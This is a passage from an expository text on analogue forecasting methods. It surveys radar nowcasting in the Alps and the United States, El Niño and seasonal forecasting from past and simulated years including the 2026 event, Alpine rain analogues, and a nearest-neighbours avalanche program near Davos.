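Mountains also reduce the number of quantities that have to match. Five numbers describe the airflow in NORA, whereas a hemispheric weather map can vary in dozens of independent ways. Even so, the matches must be loose, because NORA has only 71 events, and successive hours within an event are very similar. Loose matches can be enough because the method only has to predict which slopes get rain and roughly how much, not each shower.

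The archive applies to one region and one kind of weather. Between June 2007 and December 2010, NORA made forecasts in 1,389 hours, about 4% of the time. The archive also depends on the radar, so the consistent series of images ended when MeteoSwiss replaced the one on Monte Lema in 2011, much as a model upgrade ends a series of comparable forecasts.

### A test on river flow

Liechti and colleagues fed NORA's 12 rain forecasts into a model of river flow and compared the results with those from other rain forecasts over the same 1,389 hours. The rivers were the Ticino, which drains 1,515 square kilometres, and two much smaller ones, the Verzasca and the Calancasca. The table gives the Brier skill of the forecast chance that the river would exceed a given level in the next eight hours. The baseline is how often the river exceeded that level in the hours NORA's forecasts covered.

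| River and level | NORA | Latest rain held constant | COSMO-2, one starting state | COSMO-2, 25 starting states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ticino, level exceeded 30–40% of the time | 0.5–0.6 | 0.55–0.6 for three hours, then down to 0.4 | 0.5–0.6 | 0.6–0.75 |
| Ticino, exceeded 10% of the time | Almost none | None | None | 0.2–0.3 |
| Calancasca (120 km²), exceeded 5–10% of the time | 0.15–0.25 | Under 0.2 | Under 0.2 | 0.35–0.4 |

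The last column differs from the one before it only in the river model's starting state. Liechti and colleagues produced 25 versions of the previous four days of radar rain, each with plausible radar errors, to get 25 estimates of how much water was already in the ground and the rivers. This improved the forecasts more than replacing the COSMO-2 rain with NORA's did. The NORA forecast started from a single estimate, so the fair comparison is with the single-start COSMO-2 forecast, which it matched or slightly beat. A forecaster could in principle combine the two improvements by using NORA's rain with 25 starting states.

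NORA is weak at high levels on the Ticino, which are the levels that matter most for flood warnings. Liechti and colleagues recommend NORA for mountain rain in regions that lack the data for the 25 radar versions, which require a suitable network of ground stations.

### Matching whole images, quickly

Average rain and rainy area don't show where the rain is, so Foresti and colleagues tried to match the pattern itself. Each radar image had 1,681 values, on a grid of 41 by 41 squares, and the archive held 47,603 images. They reduced each image to its leading patterns, keeping ten in one example. An image then becomes a point in a ten-dimensional space, and an hour of rain (12 images) becomes a path through it. They searched for past paths close to the present one, skipping any within three hours of one already chosen.

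*Retrieval of analogue radar images for ensemble nowcasting of orographic rainfall* (Foresti, Panziera and colleagues, 2015) found that matching sequences of radar images did no better than matching single images, although sequences were expected to help by showing whether the rain was spreading or dying out. The study concluded that the recent trend in rainfall is a poor predictor of its later course. In the model of the jet stream, by contrast, a history of two variables almost made up for four missing ones. Mountain rain may be different because the matched winds already supply much of what a history would add, and because longer sequences are harder to match. The analogues gave better probabilities than Eulerian persistence, which assumes the rain stays as it is in the latest image, but persistence was more suitable for a single best forecast.

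Reducing the images to a few patterns also makes the search faster, which matters because it must finish before the next radar image arrives a few minutes later. Comparing an hour of rain with one past hour means calculating 20,172 differences with the full images and 120 with ten patterns. The reduction matters more for larger archives. A 20-year American archive of 587,680 images, each with 212,394 usable points, contains about 125 billion numbers. Describing each image with ten patterns would reduce that to about six million.

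The reduced images lose detail, and a small, violent storm may hardly affect the leading patterns. Fast searches therefore often use the reduced images to pick a few hundred candidates, then compare the full images of those candidates with a slower, more careful measure. The second stage can correct the order of the candidates, but it cannot recover a good match that the first stage missed. A forecaster can check for missed matches by running the slow search on a sample of past dates and counting how many of its best matches the fast search also finds. Some reductions are nonlinear and are designed to keep similar images close together even when no sum of a few fixed patterns describes them well.

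A further saving comes from the arithmetic of sequences. Let q(1) to q(m) be one coefficient in the m latest images, and let a(i+1) to a(i+m) be the same coefficient in a past sequence. The squared distance between them is

Σ (q(j) − a(i+j))² = Σ q(j)² + Σ a(i+j)² − 2·Σ q(j)·a(i+j)

The first sum is the same for every past sequence. The second only gains one value and loses one when the program moves to the next starting time. The third is a sliding product, which a standard algorithm, the fast Fourier transform, can calculate for every starting time at once. The transform saves little computation for sequences of 12 images but a great deal for sequences of several hundred.

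### Twenty years of radar over the United States

The larger American archive covers most of the United States east of the Rocky Mountains, where no single mountain range fixes the position of the rain. In *Probabilistic comparison of the information in the rainfall field*, Atencia and Zawadzki used radar maps from October 1995 to June 2015, one every 15 minutes, with a resolution of about four kilometres. They estimated that about 45 billion rain maps were possible and that the archive held 0.001% of them. Their estimate is the square of the number of points on the map, which is far too low, because there are 2 to the power of 212,394 ways to label each point wet or dry. By either count, 20 years of data are too few to find a match for a whole rain map.

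They argued that a forecaster doesn't need a perfect match, because weather models are imperfect too. They illustrated this with two forecasts of Lorenz's three-variable model. One used slightly wrong parameters but started from exactly the right state, like a faulty weather model with perfect observations. The other used the right parameters but started from a slightly different state, like an analogue. Errors grew in both, so forecasts from a mediocre match can be competitive with those from a mediocre model.

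Their search applied five conditions in turn:

- the past rain pattern must correlate well with the present one;
- it may be displaced on the map, but only to places with similar terrain;
- the maps from the preceding 45 minutes must also agree, so that the rain is moving and changing in a similar way;
- the time of day and the time of year must be similar;
- the large-scale weather must be similar, as measured by temperature at 500 hectopascals, humidity at 700 and vertical motion at 850.

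For example, the search matched the rain at 7:00 on 18 April 2008 with rain at 5:45 on 15 March 1997. The three large-scale variables represent the instability, moisture and lifting that rain requires. Atencia and Zawadzki chose them after comparing many alternatives, and the choice affected the results somewhat.

A test of the method covered 26 rain events between 30 April and 12 June 2013. For each event, it compared forecasts from 26 past cases with those from an ensemble of 26 model runs, up to 24 hours ahead. All but one of the model runs had started from radar observations, so both methods used the current rain. Each method gave the probability of at least 0.3 millimetres of rain an hour at each point. The analogue probabilities had a significantly better Brier score and also separated wet places from dry ones better.

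The individual past cases were much less useful than the probabilities from all 26 together. Part of the reason is that small features of a rain map soon become unpredictable, and Surcel and colleagues (2015) devised a way of measuring this. They split each of N forecast maps into features of different widths and calculated

R = (sum of the variances of the N maps) / (variance of their sum)

for each width. If the maps have nothing in common at that width, the variances simply add up and R is 1. If the maps are identical, R is 1/N. For nine model runs from 24 April 2008, R reached 1 for all features narrower than 76 kilometres after ten hours, and by the end of the forecast for those narrower than about 300. A single forecast of an individual shower ten hours ahead is therefore mostly guesswork, whether it comes from a model or an archive. By the same measure, the 26 past cases and the 26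 model runs of 2013 had lost similar amounts of detail from the sixth hour onwards.

The result is impressive for a method that uses no equations of motion, but 0.3 millimetres an hour is light rain. A method could do well at that threshold and still miss downpours, which have fewer close matches. The 26 events also come from a single spring. In a 2015 paper, Atencia and Zawadzki compared analogues from a 15-year archive with extrapolation plus random perturbations, the main competing method in the first hours. They had only four events, found strengths and weaknesses in both methods, and suggested combining the two.

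### Combining past cases with a model

Analogues and model runs tend to be wrong in different ways. Atencia and Zawadzki found that the uncertainty in one ensemble was only weakly related to the uncertainty in the other, so each contained information that the other lacked. To merge them, they looked for the rain map x that minimises

J = (x − m)ᵀ B⁻¹ (x − m) + (x − a)ᵀ A⁻¹ (x − a)

where m and a are the averages of the model runs and the analogues, and B and A are the covariance matrices of the two ensembles. At a single point this weights each forecast by one over its variance, as in data assimilation, so the merged map relies on whichever ensemble agrees better with itself at that point.

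The formula fails where an ensemble's members agree on a wrong forecast. If all 26 model runs are dry at a location, their variance there is zero and the model gets all the weight, even if most of the analogues are wet. Atencia and Zawadzki corrected this by adding a small constant to every variance. Suppose the model predicts no rain with zero variance, and the analogues predict 4 millimetres an hour with a variance of 4. The merged forecast is 0. Adding a constant of 1 changes the variances to 1 and 5 and the weights to 5/6 and 1/6, which raises the forecast to 0.67 millimetres an hour. In a trial on an area of 64 by 64 points, the merged map looked more realistic than one with the same weights everywhere, but this was judged only by eye, without a score.

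### Neural networks and the archive

A neural network learns from a radar archive during training, by adjusting millions of internal weights until it can predict the next images in past sequences from the preceding ones. It then makes forecasts without searching the archive. It can learn how rain typically grows and decays, but it does not show which past storms a forecast resembles. A network trained to minimise the average error also tends to produce blurred rain, for the same reason that an average of many analogues does. *Generative* networks avoid this by drawing one realistic outcome at a time, and repeated draws give an ensemble.

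*Spread/Error relationship and spatial error structure of precipitation ensemble nowcasting* (Bonte, De Cruz and colleagues, 2026) compared one such network, LDCast, with STEPS over Belgium. Both ensembles were slightly too narrow, so the real rain fell outside their range somewhat more often than it should have. That the fault was small is encouraging, because LDCast had been trained on radar data from another region. An archive search is harder to transfer to a new region. NORA's past cases show where rain falls on the slopes above Lago Maggiore, and they would be of no use in Belgium.

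A program can also retrieve past radar sequences that resemble the present one and give them to a neural network as additional input. The network then adapts what followed those sequences to the current situation. The downscaling system that starts each ensemble member from a similar past date already works in much this way, though it adds detail to a model's forecast and does not nowcast from radar.

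These methods can't be ranked from their tests, because each was compared with different forecasts in different conditions. NORA was compared with persistence and COSMO-2 in mountain rain, Atencia and Zawadzki's method with a model ensemble in an American spring, and LDCast with STEPS over Belgium. A fair comparison would run all of them on the same storms, with the same thresholds, and score heavy rain separately. Extrapolation is still used in daily operation. The Royal Meteorological Institute of Belgium (2026) combines nowcasts from a version of STEPS with an ensemble from a 1.3-kilometre weather model to forecast from the next few minutes to 48 hours ahead.

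## Can past or simulated years forecast El Niño and the seasons?

Past radar images help forecast rain a few hours ahead because mountains hold the rain in place. The surface temperature of the tropical Pacific can keep its pattern for months and affects the weather far away, so seasonal forecasters watch it closely.

The trade winds normally push warm surface water west across the Pacific. The water collects near Indonesia, while cold water rises off Peru and Ecuador. During *El Niño* the winds weaken, the warm water spreads back east and the heaviest rain moves with it. The smaller temperature contrast across the ocean weakens the winds further, so the warming reinforces itself for several months. *La Niña* is the opposite state, with stronger winds and a colder eastern Pacific. Scientists call this irregular cycle the El Niño–Southern Oscillation, or ENSO. They usually track it with the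 *Niño-3.4 index*, the average sea surface temperature anomaly in a box on the equator between 170°W and 120°W. El Niño conditions begin at about 0.5 °C above normal.

### Why the ocean is easier to match

The top three metres of the sea hold about as much heat as all the air above them. The ocean therefore takes a long time to warm or cool, and a small difference between two ocean states grows far more slowly than one between two states of the atmosphere.

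The tropical ocean also varies in fewer independent ways. Ding, Newman and colleagues (2018) note in *Skillful Climate Forecasts of the Tropical Indo-Pacific Ocean Using Model-Analogs* that two patterns together explain more than half of the variation in the tropical Indian and Pacific Oceans. Their forecasts suggest about ten effective degrees of freedom, compared with dozens for hemispheric weather maps.

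Heat below the ocean surface gives some warning of El Niño. According to the Climate Prediction Center's regular briefing *ENSO* (2026), the upper 300 metres along the equator hold the most heat just before El Niño and in its early stages. Two months with the same surface temperature can therefore be followed by very different conditions if one has much more warm water underneath.

El Niño usually builds in the northern summer and autumn, peaks in winter and fades by spring. September's temperature in the Niño-3.4 box is a fairly good guide to the following February's, but February's is a poor guide to July's. Forecasters therefore compare a month only with the same month in other years, so each year of records supplies one candidate analogue.

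### NOAA's case against analogue years

The simplest seasonal forecast picks a few past years that developed like the present one, which forecasters call *analogue years*, and assumes the coming months will also be similar. NOAA's ENSO Blog tried this method in 2014, when models kept predicting an El Niño that had not arrived. Its post *Why Past ENSO Cases Aren’t the Key to Predicting the Current Case* (2014) explains why the method often works poorly.

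The test compared the Niño-3.4 index over the 13 months to September 2014 with the same months in earlier years back to 1950. The distance between two periods was the square root of the weighted sum of squared differences. The weights rose from 0.02 for the oldest month to 0.14 for August 2014, and the last four months made up half the total weight.

Of the six closest years, three stayed neutral that winter and three developed an El Niño of at least moderate strength (1 °C or more). Their January values ranged from −0.3 to 1.4 °C, a somewhat narrower range than six random years would give, but wider than that of the best physical and statistical models. This was a poor result for autumn, when recent observations usually predict the following months best.

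The author blamed the short record: only about 60 years of good observations existed at the time, and fewer of those years contained an El Niño or a La Niña. The author preferred regression on all the years, because chance variation in a small sample usually outweighs anything a few analogues can add.

One of the six analogue years, 1986, had a late-starting El Niño that continued into a second year and grew stronger. The author thought it would be foolhardy to predict a repeat from so few cases, although two models also suggested one. A very strong El Niño occurred in the winter of 2015–16. But the matching had given no reason to trust 1986 over the other five years, so one successful analogue in six is only weak evidence for the method.

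In reply to a reader, the author conceded that nobody had formally compared analogue forecasts with the leading models of the day. There were no recent scores to compare because forecasters had largely abandoned analogues over the previous two decades. The author doubted that analogues would match the models and said a fair test would need forecasts for more than 30 past years.

### An operational system for American seasons

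Forecasters once put a good deal of work into analogue forecasting. In 1988 Livezey and Barnston published an operational system for predicting seasonal temperatures in the United States, beginning with winter, and in 1989 they extended it to the rest of the year. The system was *multifield*, meaning it matched several kinds of data at once instead of a single index.

It also used *antianalogues*, past states whose anomalies are the reverse of today's. If the Pacific is 1 °C warmer than normal now and was 1 °C colder than normal in some past autumn, the forecaster reverses the anomalies of the American winter that followed, so a winter 2 °C colder than normal becomes a forecast of 2 °C warmer than normal. This doubles the number of candidates, but the gain is small if many quantities have to match.

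Ding and colleagues credit forecasts of this kind with "some success", but that was not enough to keep analogues in use alongside newer statistical methods and models. Reversing a past state also assumes that warm and cold events mirror each other. Constructed analogues make the same assumption when they give a past year a negative weight. Ding and colleagues later tested that assumption with a far larger archive.

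### Searching simulated years

The observed record is too short, so Ding and colleagues searched simulated ones. Climate centres routinely run their models for hundreds or thousands of years with constant greenhouse gases to see how the simulated climate varies by itself. A *model-analogue* is a month from such a run that resembles the real ocean now. The simulated months that followed it serve as the forecast, so no new simulation is needed.

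They described each state by the anomalies of two quantities, sea surface temperature and sea surface height, on a two-degree grid from 30°S to 30°N across the Indian and Pacific Oceans. Height stands in for the heat below the surface, because a thick layer of warm water raises the sea level. Leaving it out made the forecasts much worse. The distance between an observed state x and a simulated state y is

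d² = Σ (x/σₓ − y/σᵧ)²

The sum runs over both quantities and all grid points, and σₓ and σᵧ are the typical sizes of the observed and simulated anomalies. Every grid point has equal weight, although researchers have since trained neural networks to choose the weights.

For each starting month, the forecast was the unweighted average of what followed the 15 closest states from each of four models. The forecasts ran up to 12 months ahead from 336 starting months between December 1981 and November 2009. They were compared with forecasts from the North American Multimodel Ensemble, in which forecasters start the same four models from observations and run them forward. The table shows the average correlation between the forecast and observed temperature maps six months ahead, over the whole region, and which method had the smaller error in the Niño-3.4 index.

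| Model | Years simulated | Model-analogues | Model started from observations | Smaller Niño-3.4 error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CM2.1 | 4,000 | 0.34 | 0.34 | Model-analogues |
| CM2.5 FLOR | 700 | 0.29 | 0.39 | No clear difference |
| CCSM4 | 1,100 | 0.32 | 0.37 | Model-analogues |
| CESM1 | 700 | 0.34 | 0.37 | No clear difference |

Model-analogues did as well as the full models where El Niño develops, and better along the equator and the South American coast. In the central and eastern equatorial Pacific, the correlation at six months reached 0.7. Model-analogues did worse over the Indian Ocean and much of the western Pacific, so three of the four models have lower map correlations.

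In tests with CM2.1, the number of matches made more difference than the length of the simulation. Most of the improvement came from using five matches instead of one, and 10 to 20 matches gave the best results. About 500 simulated years were nearly as good as 3,800. The distance formula of Platzer and colleagues may explain this, since in ten dimensions an eightfold increase in the archive brings the matches only about 19% closer.

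Including the change since the previous month in the search did not help either. Surface height already provides much of the information about heat below the surface that a history of surface temperatures would.

### Why the model's own climate helps, and what it costs

Every climate model has a slightly wrong climate. Suppose that the sea in some region is normally 27 °C, that the model's normal is 26 °C, and that the sea is now 28 °C. A conventional forecast starts the model at 28 °C, two degrees above its own normal. The model then cools partly because it is returning to its usual climate, which forecasters call *drift*. They estimate the average drift from past forecasts and subtract it, but they may have fewer than 30 years of such forecasts.

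A second problem, *initialization shock*, arises when the observed winds, temperatures and currents don't balance each other in the model. The run then adjusts abruptly, and the errors grow.

The model-analogue search avoids both problems. It looks for simulated months when the sea is at 27 °C, one degree above the model's normal. If the simulated sea is at 27.5 °C six months later, 1.5 degrees above normal, the forecast for the real sea is 28.5 °C. The starting state comes from the model's own run, so there is no drift or imbalance to correct. Ding and colleagues think that initialization shock explains at least part of why conventional forecasts had larger errors off South America, where the difference between the methods was greatest.

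Using anomalies removes errors in the model's average climate, but not in how its climate varies. In CM2.1, El Niño warming lies too far west, and no simulated month matched the observed temperatures in both the eastern and the western Pacific. The peaks of the great El Niños of 1982–83 and 1997–98 were also hard to match in all four models, although the six-month forecasts still reproduced both events.

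The archive was large enough for Ding and colleagues to test antianalogues properly. They searched for states opposite to the observed one and reversed what followed. This worked about as well as ordinary matching six months ahead in the central Pacific, so the ocean there behaves almost linearly and regression should do well. Antianalogues were clearly worse close to South America, where strong warm and cold events are not mirror images and ordinary matching captures behavior that regression misses.

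Model-analogues also need about a tenth of the computing that conventional model forecasts do, since forecasting 28 past years with 15 runs started every month takes over 5,000 simulated years. A centre that develops a new model could therefore use model-analogues to estimate the model's seasonal skill as soon as it has finished one long run.

### How far ahead could it work?

To test forecasts beyond 12 months, Ding and colleagues treated the first 200 years of each model's simulation as the real ocean, searched the remaining years for matches, and made forecasts up to 24 months ahead. They counted a forecast as useful while its correlation with the simulated outcome stayed at 0.6 or more.

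| Model | Part of the equatorial Pacific | Useful for |
|---|---|---|
| CM2.1 | West | 20 months |
| CM2.1 | East | About 8 months |
| CM2.5 FLOR | Centre | 16 months |
| CCSM4 | Centre | 12 months |
| CESM1 | Centre | 24 months |

An earlier study estimated the limit for CM2.1 by the usual method of restarting the model many times with small changes, and also found about 20 months. The model-analogue forecasts also met a stricter test. If a forecasting model is perfect and the ensemble very large, the correlation r and the typical error ε, measured in standard deviations, must satisfy r² + ε² = 1, so a correlation of 0.8 goes with an error of 0.6. The forecasts satisfied this to within a few per cent in nearly all places, even though the matches differed noticeably from their targets.

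These limits apply to a simulated ocean that the archive describes perfectly. The models' limits for the central Pacific differ by a factor of two, so they cannot all be right for the real ocean. Skill in a second year is plausible for some starting months, but this study's real-ocean forecasts don't test it.

### A weather generator for Europe

The ocean has less influence on Europe, and the effect of the atmosphere's starting state soon fades there. Yiou and Déandréis, in *Stochastic Ensemble Climate Forecast with an Analogue Model*, examined how well an analogue method could still predict averages over several weeks. One target was the *North Atlantic Oscillation*, the varying difference in pressure between the high near the Azores and the low near Iceland. When the difference is large, westerly winds bring storms and mild air to western Europe.

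Their *weather generator* takes one day at a time. It

1. takes the 20 past days whose sea-level pressure maps most resemble the current one, from a record that begins in 1948;
2. draws one of them at random, favouring similar calendar dates and well-correlated maps;
3. moves to the day that followed it, and notes the temperature or oscillation index observed then;
4. searches again from that day, and repeats until the end of the forecast.

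Repeating the procedure 100 times gives an ensemble. The random draws resemble those of Paparella and colleagues, and the day-by-day search resembles Van den Dool's 12-hour steps. Yiou and Déandréis matched pressure over the whole North Atlantic to forecast the North Atlantic Oscillation, and over western Europe to forecast temperatures at Berlin, De Bilt, Toulouse, Orly and Madrid. For 1970 to 2010, they forecast the average over the next 5, 10, 20, 40 or 80 days, excluding the days being forecast from the search.

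They scored the ensembles with the *continuous ranked probability score*,

CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − H(x − y))² dx

where F(x) is the share of ensemble members at or below x, y is the outcome, and H is 0 below the outcome and 1 from there up. The score for a single forecast is simply its error. If two members predict 2 and 4 and the outcome is 3, the score is 0.5, whereas a single forecast of 4 would score 1. Lower is better.

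For the oscillation, the correlation between the middle of the ensemble and the outcome was 0.65 to 0.82 for five-day averages and 0.45 to 0.77 for ten-day averages. It was higher in January than in July, and still clearly positive at 20 days but not beyond 40. The generator did about 45% better than persistence at every lead time, and also did better than climatology. Up to 20 days, it did better than a simple regression model that predicted each day's pressure pattern from the day before.

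For temperature, the correlations were clearly positive up to 20 days at most stations. Madrid in summer was the exception, probably because evaporation from the soil affects its temperature more than the large-scale winds do. The improvement over climatology levelled off at about 20% even for 80-day averages.

These figures make the method look better at long leads than it is, because a 40-day average includes the first few days, which are the easiest to forecast. Suppose the weather on each day were independent, and a method predicted the first five days perfectly and nothing after that. Its forecast would have a correlation of √(5/T) with the average over T days, which is 0.5 for 20 days and 0.35 for 40. Yiou and Déandréis think something like this happens in their results, since their simulated sequences settle towards climatology after 10 to 20 days.

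Yiou and Déandréis could not fully explain the method's lasting advantage over climatology. One possible cause is that they built the climatology ensemble by adding random noise to the usual value for the date, with the variance of the observed averages. If that variance included the difference between summer and winter, the temperature baseline was far too wide and easy to beat. They set the method's limit at 40 days and say it can't compete with a full atmospheric model, but they recommend it as a tougher baseline for judging other forecasts.

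### Past years come from a cooler climate

Warming makes old years worse matches for recent ones. If the whole tropical ocean is 0.5 °C warmer than in the period that defines "normal", a year without El Niño reaches the El Niño threshold. A search of raw temperatures would then pair an ordinary recent year with a weak El Niño from decades ago.

NOAA now uses a relative index to avoid this. According to the October 2026 edition of the Climate Prediction Center's *El Niño/Southern Oscillation (ENSO) Diagnostic Discussion* (2026), forecasters subtract the average anomaly of the tropics between 20°N and 20°S:

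relative index = c × (Niño-3.4 anomaly − tropical average anomaly)

The constant c makes the relative index vary as much as the traditional one. The choice of index can change the diagnosis. In June 2026 the consultancy Climate Impact Company reported in *Possible Record Strength Oceanic El Nino in 2026* (2026) that the traditional index had shown El Niño conditions for several months, while the relative index had only just begun to show them.

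Subtracting one number cannot remove a trend that differs from place to place. Between 1982 and 2009 the Indian Ocean and the western Pacific warmed much more than the eastern equatorial Pacific, which changed the temperature contrasts that drive the winds. This uneven warming may explain why model-analogues forecast the Indian Ocean poorly, since the simulations held greenhouse gases constant. In one informal test, Ding and colleagues searched an early part of the CM2.5 run that contained an accidental warming trend, and the Indian Ocean forecasts improved. They suggest instead searching many parallel simulations with rising greenhouse gases, which, unlike the observational record, would supply plenty of years from a climate as warm as today's.

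The effects of El Niño also depend on the actual temperature. A forecaster who uses the American winter of 1982–83 as an analogue has to decide how much warming to add for the decades since. Rain is harder to adjust, because warmer air holds more moisture and storms don't all strengthen by the same amount. In 2026 El Niño added to a marine heatwave off California that long-term ocean warming had already strengthened. Weather West, a blog on California's climate, reported subtropical species in places where nobody had seen them even during earlier very strong El Niños.

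### The El Niño of 2026

The El Niño that developed in 2026 left forecasters with almost no comparable years. In early December, the World Meteorological Organization (WMO), the United Nations agency for weather and climate, described it as the strongest since modern records began in 1950 in its *El Niño/La Niña Update (November 2026)* (2026). WMO expected it to peak in December or January and put the chance of El Niño conditions at nearly 100% through March 2027 and at 80% for March to May.

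The Climate Prediction Center was more cautious about the record in its *ENSO Diagnostic Discussion* (2026) of 12 November. The relative Niño-3.4 index had reached 2.5 °C, and the centre gave a chance of about 60% that the October to December average would be at least that high, which would exceed every El Niño since 1950. A month earlier it had put the chance at 83%.

The early warnings came mainly from models; an average of past years could not have predicted a record. NOAA's May outlook put the odds of a "very strong" event at no more than 37%, according to Skeptical Science's *What's a 'super El Niño'?* (2026). The odds for October to December were 62% in June, as the University of Miami's *The ENSO Update* (2026) reported, and 81% in July.

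Even a forecast of "very strong" had few precedents. The Inertia (2026) quotes a count of 28 El Niños since 1950, of which only three were very strong (1982–83, 1997–98 and 2015–16). The US Geological Survey (USGS) adds 1991–92, and warns that so few cases limit what land and water managers can learn from analogues about 2026–27. It also notes that the four events differed, with the water particularly warm off South America in 1982–83 and 1997–98. In this respect, only those two closely resemble the 2026 event, which at the end of November had a weekly anomaly of 5.2 °C off Peru and Ecuador but only 0.3 °C around the date line.

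Forecasters still used past years, mostly to judge how the event would develop and end. Weatherzone (2026), an Australian weather service, compared sea temperatures in May 2026 with those in May 1997 and May 2015 and found similar early stages. The comparison suggested a very strong event, as the models did.

Climate Impact Company's *Upper Ocean Heat Rivals 1997-98 El Nino Now* (2026) looked at the eight strongest El Niños since 1950, which lasted 12 to 18 months. La Niña followed five, neutral conditions followed two, and El Niño soon returned after one. The consultancy inferred that El Niño would last through most of 2027 and that any switch to La Niña would come late that year at the earliest.

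Five cases out of eight is weak evidence for a La Niña. If the eight were independent draws from an unchanging climate, the true chance could lie anywhere between about 25% and 90%. The consultancy reached eight cases only by including events much weaker than the one it was forecasting.

*Super El Niño forecast shows extreme second peak in 2027* (Skinner, 2026) reports that ECMWF's projections show a second surge of warm water near Peru and Ecuador in April or May 2027. In December, the meteorologist Ben Noll compared this forecast to 1982–83, the last El Niño with two such peaks. The 1982–83 event can show what a second peak might do, such as prolonging floods in western South America, but a single case from more than 40 years ago is weak evidence that one will happen.

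## Does the method work for rivers, snow, storms and the solar wind?

Analogue forecasts tend to do best when a few quantities govern the outcome, when people have carefully recorded many past cases, and when the physical model is weak or too slow to use. The number of past cases varies widely: a ski patrol that has kept daily records for 20 years has thousands of days to search, while a forecaster looking for precedents for the El Niño of 2026 has three or four events. Alpine rain, avalanches, hurricane tracks and the solar wind meet the three conditions to different degrees. Turbulence researchers use analogues as Lorenz did in 1969, to measure how quickly similar states diverge.

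### Daily rain and floods in the Alps

French hydrologists forecast daily rain in mountain basins by taking the large-scale flow from a weather model and the local rain from an archive. The method builds on work by Duband in 1970.

The search first finds the past days whose maps of geopotential height have the lowest Teweles–Wobus scores against the forecast map, and so the most similar winds. From these, it keeps the days when the air was about as moist as in the forecast. Rain gauge measurements from those days give the probabilities.

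Suppose a model predicts a strong south-westerly wind and enough water vapour above the basin to make a layer of water 30 millimetres deep if it all condensed. The archive holds five past days.

| Past day | Teweles–Wobus score | Water vapour (mm) | Rain (mm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 32 | 29 | 48 |
| B | 34 | 14 | 6 |
| C | 35 | 31 | 55 |
| D | 37 | 16 | 9 |
| E | 62 | 30 | 3 |

The first step keeps days A to D, whose average rain is 29.5 millimetres. The second keeps only A and C, which raises the average to 51.5 millimetres. Day E was just as moist, but the wind blew from another direction and hardly any rain fell, so a search on moisture alone would have wrongly included it.

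Horton, Jaboyedoff and colleagues (2012) adapted the method to the western Swiss Alps. For two rain gauges, at Binn and Les Marécottes, they mapped the areas where the pressure pattern was most informative about the rain. Some patterns that lead to heavy rain have precursors in distant places a week earlier, so in principle they could use the archive to predict the pattern too. They found that this worked rather poorly and recommended using a global model for this instead.

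The University of Lausanne developed analogue precipitation forecasts for the Minerve project, which aimed to lower flood peaks on the Rhône by holding water back in dams. According to the university's *Statistical precipitation forecasting for the Minerve project*, the forecasting software, Atmoswing, has been in operation since mid-2011. The team tried many other weather variables and confirmed the traditional order of matching circulation first and moisture second. Its new settings outperformed earlier versions of the method, but that comparison doesn't show how much any version improves on climatology.

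French researchers first developed the method for small basins in south-east France, where floods follow heavy rain within hours. Ben Daoud, Sauquet and colleagues (2016) improved it and applied it to a large river basin in *Daily quantitative precipitation forecasts based on the analogue method*. The French thesis *Améliorations et développements d’une méthode* uses rain forecasts from analogues as input to a river flow model for the Saône and the Seine, which gives useful flow forecasts about a week ahead.

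River flow forecasts can be useful a week ahead even if the rain forecasts are not, because a large river rises slowly and much of the water that will pass a town in five days is already in the ground or upstream. On the Ticino, better estimates of that water improved the flow forecasts more than analogue rain forecasts did. Large basins also need rain scenarios that are consistent from place to place and from day to day. French flood services sorted the cells of a national weather grid into 30 groups to limit the number of separate searches, but they still had to solve this consistency problem afterwards.

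### Avalanches: a list of ten similar days

An avalanche starts when a layer in the snow can no longer support the weight on it. Nobody can measure the layers on every slope, so a physical calculation lacks most of its starting data. Weather and snow depth are easy to measure, and ski patrols record the avalanches they see or set off.

*Two Years Experience of Operational Avalanche Forecasting Using the Nearest Neighbours Method* (Buser, 1989) describes NXD, a program that the safety service of the Parsenn ski area, near Davos, tested for two winters. Each day the patrolmen typed in 13 weather and snow values, measured or estimated for a single site. The program adjusted some of them, such as snow depth, for the season. It then added up the squared differences between that day's values and those of each day in the past 20 years, and printed the ten days with the smallest totals, along with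 the avalanches recorded on them. The process took less than a minute.

The printout also gave the distance between the current day and the day before, which the patrolmen could use to judge how close the matches were. On 18 December 1987, a warm and rainy day, all ten matches were more like the current day (distances of 8.3 to 13.1) than the day before was (14.7).

Only one of those ten days, 24 December 1977, had any avalanches on record. That implies a 10% probability, yet small avalanches came down across the whole area on the day being forecast. The figure is low because seven of the ten matches fell in May, June, October or November, when nobody was skiing and nobody would have recorded an avalanche. One of the three winter matches had avalanches, and they were of the same kind as those the patrol saw on the forecast day.

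Although statistical methods had scored about 80%, Buser preferred real days to probabilities because the patrolmen did not know what to do with a percentage, and he feared that they might mistake a probability for a degree of danger. A list of past avalanches gives the slope, size and cause of each one, whether a skier, an explosive charge or nothing visible. After reading one list, a patrolman remarked that he "wouldn't have thought of that slope". Experienced patrolmen can also reject a match, for instance because a slope that slid in 1977 has no snow today.

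The list can also help the patrol use fewer explosives. On 2 March 1988 it included four of the six avalanches the patrol reported, and blasting most slopes facing between west-south-west and north appeared unnecessary from the list. On at least one other day, the patrol decided against blasting because the ten matches had no significant avalanche activity.

The method was weaker during long snowfalls, when the list included slopes that the patrol had cleared the day before. After heavy snow, the patrol usually went straight to work and looked at the list later.

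A subtler problem is that successful warnings change the archive. On 10 March 1988 a skier died outside the marked runs, and skiers had set off three avalanches on the matched days. If patrols use such lists to keep skiers away, the next similar day will enter the archive without an avalanche, and eventually all ten matches may look safe. Rain forecasts don't have this problem, because they don't affect the rain. Avalanche archives therefore need to record precautions as well as avalanches. The Parsenn service took a step towards this in the winter of 1986–87, when it began to log blasts that released no avalanche.

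Buser's evidence that the program worked is that the patrol bought its own computer to keep running it. This shows that the patrolmen found the program useful, but not that it was better than their own judgement, which they had usually formed before they read the list.

Avalanche forecasts are hard to score because avalanche days are rare. *Verification of nearest-neighbours interpretations in avalanche forecasting* illustrates how measures of accuracy depend on how often the event occurs. Suppose, using invented figures, that avalanches occur on 50 days out of 1,000, and that the patrol can choose how many of the ten matched days must have had avalanches before it issues a warning.

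| Rule | Avalanche days caught | False alarms | Days forecast correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never warn | 0 of 50 | 0 | 95.0% |
| Warn if three or more matches had avalanches | 25 of 50 | 30 | 94.5% |
| Warn if at least one did | 45 of 50 | 200 | 79.5% |

The useless rule has the highest accuracy. A patrol responsible for skiers' lives would probably choose the third rule, and a road authority that loses money with every closure might choose the second.

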